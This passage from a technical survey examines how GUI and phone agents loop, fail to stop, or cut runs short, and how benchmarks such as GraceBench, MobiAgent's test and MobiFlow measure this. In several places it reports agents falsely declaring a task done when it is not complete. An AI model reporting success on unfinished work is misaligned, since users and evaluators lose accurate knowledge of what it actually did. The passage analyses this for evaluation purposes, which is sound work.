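The share of steps in loops ranges from 7% to 50% across the seven rules, excluding the final declaration. A loop rate therefore means little unless the rule used to calculate it is also given. All seven rules find a loop in the run, but the screenshot comparison would have flagged one at step 6 even if the rest of the run had gone perfectly.

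### How accurate the rules are

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested several rules for detecting cycles on 1,575 labelled runs of a stock-market assistant. Only 57 runs contained what they call a bad cycle, in which the agent repeats work without learning anything new. Precision is the share of flagged runs that had a bad cycle, and recall is the share of bad cycles that the rule found.

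| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of calls repeats unusually often | 30% | 88% |
| Two related steps have very similar outputs | 16% | 91% |
| Repeated sequence, then a check for similar outputs | 62% | 86% |

Many false alarms from the similarity rule came from share-price tables, which looked alike even when they belonged to different companies. Two product pages with the same layout could cause the same problem in a GUI. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the labelled runs, so the rules would probably do somewhat worse on new runs.

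Precision depends on how common loops are. Fewer than 4% of these runs had a bad cycle. If half had one, roughly the share in GraceBench, the repeated-sequence rule would have a precision of about 90% at the same error rates. A rule may therefore be precise enough for studying a weak agent even if it raises too many false alarms to be useful for monitoring a reliable product.

Language models can also judge whole runs, but they may overlook loops. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs of web agents and mark those in which the agent repeated actions without progress. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, found only 17% of these runs when given both the final screenshot and a text description of the final page. With neither, it found 59% but raised more false alarms. The final page may have led it to give less weight to the steps. A newer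 model may do better, but its recall needs checking before use.

Suitable test data for phone agents is scarce. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 phone runs for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* and gave annotators a form with a field for repetition cycles, but the labels they released cover only success.

A sensible procedure is to search widely with cheap rules and then check the candidates for progress:

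1. Crop out the clock and mask adverts in the screenshots.
2. Flag repeated actions, unchanged screens, and returns to a screen that the agent has already visited.
3. Compare neighbouring blocks of one to four steps to find alternating actions.
4. For each candidate, have a person or a tested model decide whether the repetition brought the task any closer to completion.
5. Read a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many loops the rules missed.
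6. Record the first and last step of each loop, and state whether the first attempt counts.

### GraceBench

GraceBench is the most detailed measurement of loops in GUI agents so far. Agents carry out its 169 tasks on physical Android phones, in ten apps that include Douyin, Xiaohongshu and the map service Amap. An AI agent explored the apps to draft maps of their screens and the transitions between them, and people reviewed the drafts. The finished maps contain 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions.

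Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested 11 models at temperature 0. Each model attempted every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with detailed instructions for a route that works. This gave 3,718 runs, each limited to 15 actions.

The harness recorded video throughout and cut it into one clip per step. An AI evaluator used the clips to match the screens to the map and gave each step one of four labels:

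- **On path:** the step follows a valid route to the goal.
- **Stagnation:** nothing meaningful changes.
- **Deviation:** the agent leaves the valid routes.
- **Recovery:** the agent returns to a valid route.

Loops are recorded separately, because a loop can consist of steps that each look acceptable, such as opening the right menu several times.

To audit the labels, human experts reviewed 3,487 steps, about a tenth of those with available video. They saw five frames per step and didn't know which model had acted or how the evaluator had labelled the step. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.87 for loops, 0.80 for deviations and 0.77 for recoveries. The loop labels seem fairly reliable, at least for the nine models audited. The audit left out UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, the two models trained specifically for GUI work, because their videos were not in the collection.

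**Loop burden.** The main loop measure is the share of steps that looping runs spend in loops. Let L be the number of steps inside loops in a run, and D the number of all its steps except the declaration that the task is complete. Waiting counts towards D, since it uses up the step limit. Then

loop burden = (sum of L over all runs with a loop) / (sum of D over the same runs).

The sleep timer run has L = 7 and D = 14, so its loop burden is 50%. The combined figure gives longer runs more weight. If the only other looping run had two loop steps out of six, the combined figure would be 9/20, or 45%.

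Loop burden excludes runs without a loop, so it needs to be read together with loop incidence, the share of runs that contain one. Suppose agent A loops in 10% of its runs and spends 80% of the steps in those runs in loops, while agent B loops in 60% of its runs and spends 40% of the steps in loops. If all runs are equally long, A spends 8% of its total steps in loops and B spends 24%, yet A's loop burden is twice as high. Loop burden can also rise when an agent improves, if the agent learns to avoid short loops and only long ones remain.

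The step limit also affects loop burden. An agent that gets stuck at step 8 and never escapes has a burden of 53% with a limit of 15 steps, but 86% with a limit of 50. Figures from benchmarks with different limits are therefore not comparable.

**Failed and successful runs.** Loops were much more common in failed runs, and they also took up more of the run.

| | Successful, detailed instructions | Failed, detailed instructions | Successful, short instructions | Failed, short instructions |
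|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a loop | 21% | 65% | 27% | 65% |
| Loop burden | 43% | 64% | 48% | 61% |
| Steps that deviate | 9% | 31% | 14% | 36% |

Multiplying incidence by burden gives a rough estimate of the share of steps lost to loops. With detailed instructions, this was about 42% for failed runs and 9% for successful runs. The real figures are probably somewhat higher, since looping runs tend to be longer.

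Loops probably cause some of these failures by using up the 15 actions. But we can't tell from this comparison how many, because hard tasks can cause both loops and failure, and a run that doesn't reach its goal often has more steps in which to loop.

Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24%) contained a deviation or a loop. The published percentages imply that about 312 runs (24%) contained a loop and that the other 351 contained only a deviation. In 126 runs, the agent looped without deviating, so counting only deviations would have missed those loops.

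The same figures imply that about half of all 3,718 runs contained a loop. Roughly one in six of the looping runs succeeded, compared with just over half of the others. A loop is a strong sign of failure, but treating every looping run as a failure would misclassify nearly a quarter of the successful runs.

**Differences between models.** The table shows the results for all 11 models, with deviations for the detailed instructions only.

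| Model | Success, detailed | Success, short | Steps that deviate | Loop burden, detailed | Loop burden, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 64% | 12% | 39% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 63% | 7% | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 50% | 19% | 45% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51% | 41% | 13% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 31% | 19% | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33% | 38% | 16% | 66% | 55% |
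| Qwen3.8-Max | 27% | 31% | 21% | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 19% | 23% | 74% | 75% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 17% | 24% | 33% | 56% | 50% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10% | 15% | 51% | 51% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7% | 12% | 40% | 73% | 72% |

The two most successful models have low loop burdens, but a low burden doesn't always accompany high success. With short instructions, UI-TARS has the second-lowest burden and the second-lowest success rate. Its main problem is that half of its steps go the wrong way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeds far more often than UI-TARS, although loops take up a larger share of the steps in its looping runs. The results table doesn't give loop incidence for individual models, so readers can't tell from it which model wastes the most steps on loops overall.

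GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but returned to a valid route after only 56% to 58% of its deviations, while GUI-Owl did so after 82% to 83%. A strong model makes fewer easy mistakes, so those that remain may be harder to undo. The gap therefore may not mean that GUI-Owl is better at correcting mistakes.

Loop burden also varied between runs that a conventional benchmark would score the same. Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared pairs of models that had the same outcome on the same task and had covered the same share of the required route. Among pairs where both runs succeeded and both contained a loop, 42% differed in loop burden by at least 20 percentage points. Among failed pairs, 50% did.

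To test whether the order of the models depended on the choice of tasks, Zhang, Liang and colleagues split the tasks in half 1,000 times and ranked the models on each half. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For loop burden, the average correlation was 0.93 with detailed instructions and 0.84 with short ones. For deviations, it was 0.95 with detailed instructions and 0.92 with short ones.

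Loop burden therefore reflects a fairly consistent difference between models, at least within these ten apps. But each model attempted each task only once per type of instruction, so the test doesn't measure how much a model's score would change if it repeated the tasks. A stable ranking also doesn't make loop burden the right measure, since an evaluator who cares about total wasted steps could reasonably rank the models differently.

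**Loops and exits.** Neither loop burden nor loop incidence measures whether the agent exited. The sleep timer run ends with a false completion. If the agent had tapped the grey option once more at step 15, the harness would have cut the run off, and it would have been a failure to exit. The run would still count once towards loop incidence, and its loop burden would rise only from 50% to 53%. An agent can also run out of steps without looping. The longest reference route in GraceBench takes 15 steps, counting the launch of the app, so a single wrong turn on that route could be enough.

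## The MobiAgent test and its termination penalty

Unlike GraceBench's loop measures, an earlier test of phone agents took points off runs that did not end properly. Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who were unconnected with GraceBench, ran the test in 2025 to compare their agent MobiAgent with three others. They described "task non-termination" as a problem that existing agents still had, and reported that MobiAgent did not have it.

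### How the benchmark scores a run

The test uses popular Chinese apps for shopping, food delivery, travel, entertainment and social networking. Outside programs rarely have a quick way to check whether a task in these apps succeeded, so each run is evaluated from its screenshots and other records.

Each task is a graph of milestones, which are screens or operations that a successful run has to pass. For the task "add milk to the shopping cart", the milestones might be opening the shopping app, reaching a product page for milk, and seeing milk in the cart. Arrows between the milestones set their order. The graph can allow several good routes, such as the search box or a category page.

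A program then looks for the milestones in the record of the run. It first searches the text in the app's description of the screen, which is fast. If that text is unavailable, it can read the screenshot or use a vision-language model. When a run doesn't fit one route through the graph, the program goes back to the last fork and tries another route.

A run that passes every milestone earns the full score, and a run that passes only some may earn partial credit. Whoever sets up the benchmark decides how much, and the paper doesn't give the values used in its own comparison.

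This method gives credit for what the agent achieved at any point in the run. Suppose an agent puts the milk in the cart and then keeps tapping "add" until the harness stops it. Unless another check covers the quantity, only a termination penalty would give this run a lower score than one that stopped correctly.

Zhang and colleagues wrote task templates at several levels of difficulty for each app and made three test cases from each template. They chose tasks that the apps could carry out at the time, so an agent would rarely be justified in reporting failure. They checked every failed run by hand, then repeated those with technical errors or impossible tasks. The manual check corrects successes that the program wrongly marked as failures, but the paper doesn't mention a similar check of runs that passed.

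### The results

The other three agents were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. MobiAgent combined a 7-billion-parameter "decider" model, which chose each action, with a 3-billion-parameter "grounder" model, which found the target on the screen.

MobiAgent scored highest in most of the apps. The paper shows the scores in a chart, without a table of exact values. In their announcement, Zhang and colleagues summarised the result as "7B model outperforms GPT-5!"

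GPT-5 failed to terminate properly in 11 app categories and Gemini in 3, while MobiAgent terminated correctly throughout. The paper gives no count for UI-TARS, the only other model in the comparison trained specifically for GUI work.

The two general models also tended to type most of the request into the app's search box, including details such as places and departure times. Some apps have an AI search that can handle this, which let the models skip most of the steps. In apps without one, their scores dropped sharply. Part of the difference in scores between apps therefore comes from their search functions.

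### Counting categories instead of runs

A category counts as affected whether the agent failed to terminate once or every time. If each category had six test cases, from two templates with three cases each, GPT-5's 11 affected categories could mean anywhere from 11 to 66 affected runs, and Gemini's 3 could mean anywhere from 3 to 18. GPT-5 probably did worse, but we can't be sure from the published counts because these ranges overlap.

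MobiAgent's result of zero affected categories is easier to interpret, because it means that no runs were affected. It doesn't prove that the agent always exits. An agent that failed to exit 4% of the time would have about a 7% chance of exiting in all 66 runs.

Chance affects the general models' results more. *MobiFlow*, a later benchmark from the same group (2026), ran several agents repeatedly on the same tasks. The progress of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied much more between attempts than that of UI-TARS-1.5 and the group's own model. In a category where GPT-5 failed to exit once, it might well have exited correctly on a second attempt.

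Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether the non-terminating runs they counted went wrong before the task was complete or after it. Their example of non-termination, endless repetition of an action, could happen at either point. They also don't state how many steps an agent could take before they classed the run as non-terminating.

### The missing penalty rule

The paper describes the penalty in one sentence. The penalty applies to tasks that the agent "could not complete or exit properly", but the paper doesn't give its size or formula, and the wording has at least three plausible readings.

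An invented example shows how much this matters. Agents A and B each attempt ten tasks. Agent A passes every milestone in all ten but never exits four of them. Agent B completes six tasks cleanly, and in the other four it passes half the milestones and then falsely declares the task done. If partial credit is proportional to the milestones passed and there is no penalty, A scores 100% and B scores 80%. The table shows their scores if the penalty reduces a run's score to zero.

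| When the penalty applies | Endings it affects | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not exit | Both kinds of cut-off | 60% | 80% |
| The task was incomplete, or the agent did not exit | Both kinds of cut-off and false completion | 60% | 60% |
| The task was incomplete, and the agent did not exit | Cut-off with the task not achieved | 100% | 80% |

Depending on the penalty, the same runs can put B ahead, produce a tie, or put A ahead. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to rely on the models' relative scores more than their absolute ones, because apps and conditions change. But an unknown penalty can alter the relative scores too.

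The first reading, which penalises only cut-offs, would particularly favour MobiAgent. Its only way to exit is "done", so it can't report failure. MobiAgent did not come first in every app, so it presumably failed some tasks. If it exited in every run, as the paper suggests, those failed runs must have ended in false completions. The penalty would then have lowered GPT-5's score without penalising any of MobiAgent's failures.

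The paper doesn't report how often any of the agents made a false completion, so a reader can't check whether this happened. The benchmark is open source, and its code may contain the rule. But the paper mentions the penalty alongside the manual checks, so Zhang and colleagues may have applied it by hand.

### A trained agent against prompted ones

Zhang and colleagues trained MobiAgent on recordings of people using phone apps, with the same small set of actions that it used in the test. GPT-5 and Gemini are general models that were prompted to do the tasks. The paper doesn't describe excluding the tested apps from MobiAgent's training data, so that data may also have covered some of them well.

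This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the complete systems. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't detect when a task is done, because the software around a model also affects whether it stops. *MobileWorld Update*, a report on using general models to control phones, notes that each model gives coordinates and formats actions in its own way. If a model writes "finished" where the software requires "done", the run may continue even though the model tried to end it.

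The 2025 paper doesn't print the prompt it used for GPT-5 and Gemini, but *MobiFlow* prints the one for its own general models. That prompt reserves "done" for completed tasks, which is sensible but could make a cautious model stop later. It also leaves out the "failed" action, which the benchmark's environment supports. A general model that recognised it was stuck could therefore only continue or falsely report success. The prompt's action list also includes "Home" three times and omits typing, although later instructions explain at length how to type.

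### What might explain MobiAgent's clean exits

Several features of MobiAgent's training could have taught it to stop. One is the balance between early and late actions from the recordings. Many tasks begin with the same actions and differ only towards the end, so Zhang and colleagues used a sample of the early actions and kept all the later ones.

This makes exits more common in the training data. For example, if a recording has eight actions and ends with "done", keeping a quarter of the first six actions and both of the last two raises the share of "done" from 13% to 29%. These proportions are invented because the paper doesn't publish the real ones.

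Zhang and colleagues also added single-step examples of situations that are hard to record, such as closing an advert, ending the current task, or going back after an error. They mixed these with examples that included the history of the run, some of it shortened. This may have taught the decider to judge the current screen instead of continuing a pattern from its history. They report that the decider handled such situations at any point in a run without interference from the history, but give no figures.

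Some of these examples may also teach the agent to end a task after an error. The agent has to use "done" for this, and the user can't distinguish that from a claim of success.

The later training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and receives a reward for good ones. For any action other than a click, the decider received a reward of 1 if the action exactly matched the recorded one and 0 otherwise. On the last screen of a recording, only "done" earned the reward, and on earlier screens it earned nothing. The reward therefore discouraged stopping too early or too late, at least on the recorded screens.

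After each round of training, Zhang and colleagues ran the models on new tasks, corrected the failed runs and added them to the training data. If a model kept going after it had finished a task, training on the corrected run could have taught it where to stop.

Any of these steps might explain the result, as might MobiAgent's general skill with the apps. Separating them would require an ablation, which means retraining the model without one of the steps and comparing the results, but the researchers published none for exits. They also left Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they built the decider from, out of the comparison, so it is unknown how often it failed to exit before the extra training. An ablation would also need to count false completions, since a model that has seen more examples of "done" could simply output it too early.

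### The 2026 benchmark leaves exits out

*MobiFlow* has the same name as the benchmark in the MobiAgent paper but a different design. It limits agents to 50 steps and runs the general models at temperature 0. None of its five measures records whether the agent exited.

| Measure | What it shows | What can happen if the agent carries on after finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of tasks completed | The definition doesn't mention exiting |
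| Completion rate | How close the agent came to the goal at its best point | No change, even if the agent undoes its work |
| Coverage rate | Share of the mapped screens that the agent visited | Can rise as the agent wanders |
| Action match rate | Share of the user's explicit instructions that the agent followed | No direct effect |
| Time to action | Average time needed to choose an action | No change if the extra steps are equally fast |

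The completion rate is a kind of partial credit. Let d(s, goal) be the smallest number of actions that lead from screen s to the goal. Going by the paper's description in words, the measure for one run is

completion rate = 1 − (smallest d(s, goal) among the visited screens) / d(start, goal).

An agent that starts eight actions from the goal and gets within two actions of it scores 75%. The formula printed in the paper omits the subtraction from 1. Taken literally, it would give every run at least 100%, because the starting screen counts as visited.

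Average time per action doesn't measure how much time a run wastes on unnecessary steps. GPT-5 took about 55 seconds to choose an action, so a run that used all 50 steps would take about 46 minutes. If it could have finished in ten steps, about 37 of those minutes would be wasted.

The table shows the main results. "Exploration" refers to a separate set of tasks with wrong paths built in, where the agent has to notice its mistake and turn back.

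| Model | Success rate | Completion rate | Completion rate, exploration | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 60% | 76% | 66% | 1.8 |
| GUI-Owl | 56% | 78% | 67% | 20 |
| MobiMind-Mixed | 54% | 73% | 59% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 63% | 70% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 60% | 65% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 52% | 60% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 42% | 53% | 17 |
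| AutoGLM-Phone | 17% | 30% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 12% | 18% | 142 |

MobiMind-Mixed is a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family as MobiAgent's. It still completed more tasks than GPT-5, but it fell behind UI-TARS-1.5, which MobiAgent had beaten in 2025. The missing termination penalty could be one reason, but the group's model, the tasks and the test environment also changed, so its effect can't be isolated.

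GPT-5 did best on the exploration tasks, 11 points ahead of MobiMind-Mixed. It was therefore fairly good at recovering from a wrong path, even though it had tended not to stop in the 2025 test. These results are compatible because an agent can recover from a mistake and reach the goal without recognising that it has finished.

Newer models have superseded all four agents from the 2025 comparison. GraceBench has already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and UI-TARS has a second version. IPADS, the institute that developed MobiAgent, has a newer model called *MobiMind-1.5-4B*. In a July 2026 test by Midscene, which makes GUI automation software, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 92 of 117 tasks from MobileWorld, another phone benchmark. The counts of 11, 3 and 0 therefore describe agents from 2025, and current models need a new test that counts individual runs and reports false completions alongside failures to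 exit.

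## Deciding when to cut a run off

The MobiAgent paper doesn't give its step limit, which matters because a run that looks like a failure to exit at step 15 might have ended properly at step 30. Whoever sets up the harness can give every run the same step limit, scale the limit to each task, cap time or money instead, or end a run early when the agent repeats itself.

### How much the step limit changes the results

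In the OSWorld tests by Han and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and at least one other model did better with a higher step limit. The table shows the success rates for all five models.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.15% | 63.14% | 68.77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.69% | 66.80% | 72.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.13% | 71.11% | 71.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.58% | 71.00% | 74.89% |
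| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.75% | 73.85% | 77.45% |

Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3 Flash by 22 points with a limit of 15 steps, but by only 9 with a limit of 100. Gemini 3 Flash presumably needs more steps for the same work, so a low limit lowers its score more. The limit can also change which model ranks higher: Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by almost 6 points at 15 steps but lost to it by 3 at 100.

Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score on office tasks fell from 69% to 65% when the step limit rose from 50 to 100. Extra steps should rarely make an agent worse, so this drop of about five tasks is probably ordinary variation between runs.

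On OSWorld, most of the gain came before step 50, but longer tasks need higher limits. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Opus 4.6 on 200 long web tasks. It completed 44.5% of them perfectly within 100 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 76.5% within 200, with the last 20 steps adding 9.5 points. The harness still cut off 29 runs at step 200. *Odysseys* calculates that the success rate would have reached at most 86% if all of these runs had succeeded. Adding 29 successes would give 91%, so about ten of the cut-off runs had presumably already counted as perfect.

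A step limit can also make a more efficient agent look more capable. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) compared two interfaces through which the same models operate a computer, with a limit of 100 steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 148 tasks with an existing interface, CUA Driver, and on 93 with the new one. Its success rate was 12.9 points higher with the new interface, mostly because of tasks where it had hit the limit with CUA Driver. With more steps, it might have completed some of those tasks with CUA Driver too. Claude Opus 5.5 never reached the limit with CUA Driver, so a higher limit would not have helped it.

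### Fixed and scaled step limits

A fixed limit is simple, but it allows as many steps for a three-step task as for a thirty-step task. AndroidWorld instead limits each task to about twice the average number of steps humans take. Rawles and colleagues introduced these limits on 18 November 2024 to give agents enough time while making the benchmark cheaper to run. Scores from before and after that date therefore reflect different limits on the same tasks.

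Setting the limit at twice the human step count leaves few spare steps in short tasks. If a person needs four steps, the agent gets eight, so opening the wrong page and going back uses half of its spare steps. In a task that takes a person 30 steps, the agent has 30 spare steps. Adding a fixed allowance to every task, say ten steps, would reduce the relative difference.

A step limit that is generous for one agent can be far too low for another. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between computer-use agents, human reference solutions took about 10 steps on average and at most 18. With a limit of 20, Claude Opus 5 ran out of steps in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89%. Doubling the limit raised Gemini's pass rate only from 3% to 13%, and it still ran out in 44% of rounds. *CLASHarness* found that the extra steps went largely into repeated commands and needless file reading,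 so a higher limit mostly adds to the cost of running such an agent.

The same numerical limit can also allow very different amounts of work. An agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) may take 100 GUI actions per OSWorld task, but looking at the screen, reading files and running shell commands don't count toward the limit. The agent built by Han and colleagues can delegate work to a coding model, which has its own limit of 20 steps. The number of model calls also varies. On 60 tasks with a 100-step limit, a basic version of that agent made 28 calls per task, while a version that checked for completion made at least 89.

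### Limits on time and money

A time limit reflects what a waiting user cares about and includes work that a step counter misses. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, allows 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. It counts a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a file to submit.

A time limit strongly favours fast models. At the speeds measured in *MobiFlow*, GPT-5 could take ten actions in ten minutes and UI-TARS-1.5 more than 300, ignoring the time the phone needs. Slow servers can cause part of such a gap, so the same model might score differently when its servers are busy.

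A spending limit avoids that problem, but the number of steps it allows changes with the provider's prices. It also requires a complete record of model calls, which can be hard to get. The costs Han and colleagues published are lower bounds because their records had gaps. For comparing agents, a step limit is usually easier to reproduce, with generous limits on time and cost as a backup.

### Cutting off repetition

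WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, normally allows 30 steps but ends a run sooner if the agent appears stuck. According to its published description, this happens when the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same observation (the agent's view of the page) or takes three invalid actions in a row.

By default, a public copy of the evaluation script instead ends a run after three identical actions in a row, without checking whether the page has changed. Three identical typing actions end the run even if other actions come between them.

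In the sleep timer run, the script's rule would have stopped the agent after its third swipe, just as "Sleep timer" came into view. The published rule would not have stopped it, because the agent never repeated an action more than three times. An evaluator should therefore check the code as well as the paper.

When the script cuts a run off, it adds a stop action to the record, with a reason such as "Same action for 3 times". Anyone who counts stop actions without reading the reasons will mistake these cut-offs for the agent's own decisions to stop.

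Cutting off a run when the agent repeats itself saves steps but removes any chance of recovery. Roughly one in six looping runs in GraceBench succeeded, and a strict rule could have turned many of those successes into failures. It would also have shortened the loops, making the measured loop burden too low. A harness can avoid some of this by requiring an unchanged screen and more repeats before it ends a run, or by first prompting the agent to try something else.

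### A cut-off run is an incomplete observation

If the harness stops a run at step 50, the evaluator knows that the agent had not exited by then, but not what it would have done at step 51. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains the standard distinction in reinforcement learning between termination and truncation. A run terminates when it reaches an end defined by the task, such as success or failure, and is truncated when something outside the task stops it, usually a time limit.

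Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's toolkit for training reinforcement learning agents, now has separate signals for a run that ends on its own and a run that is cut off. Its predecessor, Gym, originally used one signal, "done", for both, and many programs treated them as identical. In July 2022, the developers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on one common training method and found that only one handled the difference correctly, according to the foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

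The distinction matters in training because many methods estimate the value v(s) of a state s, meaning the reward the agent can still expect from there. Let r be the reward for the latest step, s′ the state it led to, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The training target y is then

y = r after a termination,

y = r + γ v(s′) otherwise, including after a truncation.

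Treating a truncation as a termination removes the second term, as if no further reward had been possible. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) used the correct target to train a simulated hopping robot in episodes of only 200 time steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

An evaluator makes a similar mistake by treating a cut-off as proof that the agent would never have exited. A cut-off shows only that the agent had not exited by the step limit, which statisticians call a censored observation. Suppose five runs have a limit of 50 steps. Three exit after 10, 20 and 30 steps, and the harness cuts off the other two. The average for the runs that exited is 20 steps, but this leaves out the two slowest runs. Counting the cut-offs as 50 steps raises the average to 32, which still underestimates how long the agent needs. The median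 is 30 no matter when the last two runs would have ended.

Methods for censored data can use the unfinished runs as well. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), for example, uses such methods to calibrate predictions of how many iterations an agent will need to succeed.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a fixed step limit as censored, because the limit applies however well the agent is doing. It excludes runs that end in a malformed reply, because the agent caused that ending. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should not treat runs cut off for repetition as ordinary censored runs. They were already going badly, so they would probably have turned out worse than the rest.

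Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as when a user needs a ticket before a sale closes. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should then know how much time is left. In one of their examples, an agent can jump once for a reward of 1 but loses 1 on every step afterwards. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which the agent can't learn without knowing how much time is left.

A GUI agent that knows it has three steps left could save its work, report failure, or prematurely declare success. Before each call, the harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* shows the model how many actions it has left. An evaluator who also shows this count should check whether false completions become more common near the limit.

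### How long to wait for a stuck agent

Suppose an agent in a loop has the same probability p of escaping at every step. The chance that it is still stuck after n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 5% chance of leaving a loop at each step (p = 0.05), the chance that it is still stuck is 46% after 15 steps, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. If it enters the loop at step 10 of a 50-step run, it has 40 steps left and a 13% chance of still being stuck at the end.

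The picture changes if escape becomes less likely as the loop gets longer. Suppose the chance starts at 5% and falls by a twentieth with each step, to 4.75%, then 4.51%, and so on. At step k of the loop, it is

p_k = 0.05 × 0.95^(k−1).

| Steps in the loop | Still stuck, constant chance | Still stuck, falling chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46% | 58% |
| 50 | 8% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| No limit | 0% | 36% |

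If the chance of escape stays constant, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps lets another 7 of every 100 stuck agents escape, with 20 extra steps run per additional escape. If the chance falls, the higher limit lets fewer than 3 more escape, with roughly 700 extra steps run for each, and more than a third of the agents would never escape.

An agent's chance of escaping a loop plausibly falls as the loop continues, because repeated text makes a language model more likely to repeat itself. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that the variety of a command-line agent's actions shrinks gradually, starting tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition begins. This also supports the idea, but only indirectly, because it covers the period before a loop and not the loop itself.

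An evaluator can estimate the escape chance from recorded runs. For each k, the estimate is the share of loops lasting at least k steps that ended at the next step. Statisticians call this rate a hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the hazard of a different event, an agent's first action that ends the episode.

The hazard may fall because easy loops end early and leave only hard ones, rather than because individual loops get harder to leave. The distinction makes little difference when choosing a limit, since waiting longer frees few agents in either case.

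### Harnesses with no effective limit

Some agent programs have no reliable limit on how long they can run. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a program can keep calling models, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. They searched for such loops in 6,549 Python projects that use language-model agents. The projects are not specific to GUI agents, but a GUI harness can have the same fault.

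The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, analyses the source code without running it. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common form and builds a graph of the loops, model calls, stored data and limits. The graph includes connections that a framework creates automatically, such as passing a tool's result back to the model. IAL-Scan then looks for cycles that can repeat costly actions or keep adding to the stored data, and checks whether a limit covers each cycle.

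This produced 340 candidates. After GPT-5.5 filtered out likely false alarms, 74 remained, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. The confirmed faults were in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total. The real share may be higher because the search could have missed some. The study counts code that could run forever, but doesn't measure how often this happens in use.

Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the faults, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no limit on turns for 14. In one NVIDIA project, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

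A run can continue indefinitely even if the code contains a limit. Hou and colleagues don't count an exit that depends on the model's output as an effective limit, because the model might never produce that output. A limit on turns within one call to an agent also doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps calling the agent.

A GUI harness could have the same gap if it retries every malformed reply but counts only the actions it carries out. The run could then stay at step 7 of 100 forever. A limit on GUI actions alone also wouldn't stop an agent that endlessly rereads files. WebArena's rule about three invalid actions would stop the first kind of run, and a time limit on the whole run would stop both.

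### Choosing and reporting a limit

One set of long runs is enough to test several limits. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which measures how well GUI agents find planted defects in software, ran agents for up to 500 actions and scored lower limits by cutting the recordings short. The agents covered new parts of the software quickly in the first 150 actions and more slowly after that, so the benchmark set its limit at 300 actions. *SceneActBench* (2026) similarly scored agents working on 3D scenes at limits from 10 to 150 steps, and their ranking changed as the limit increased.

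Scoring the same recordings at every limit removes the variation between separate runs. But this only works if the agent wasn't told its limit, which might have changed how it acted, and if the recording shows whether the task was complete at each point.

An evaluator could set and report a limit as follows:

1. Decide whether the limit belongs to the task. If users have a real deadline, show the agent the remaining time and count late runs as failures. If the limit only saves money, record the runs that reach it as unfinished.
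2. Run a sample of tasks with a high limit. Don't show the agent the limit, and turn off repetition cut-offs.
3. Score the recordings at several lower limits. Choose one beyond which no agent gains much and the order of the agents stays the same.
4. Test any repetition rule on the successful runs in the sample, and count how many it would have ended too early.
5. Add limits on total time, total cost and consecutive malformed replies, and make sure they cover everything the harness does during a run.
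6. Publish the limits with the results, along with what counts as a step and whether the agent could see how many it had left.
7. Report the share of runs that each rule ended, and give success rates for at least two step limits.

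## Deciding whether a run without an exit can count as a success

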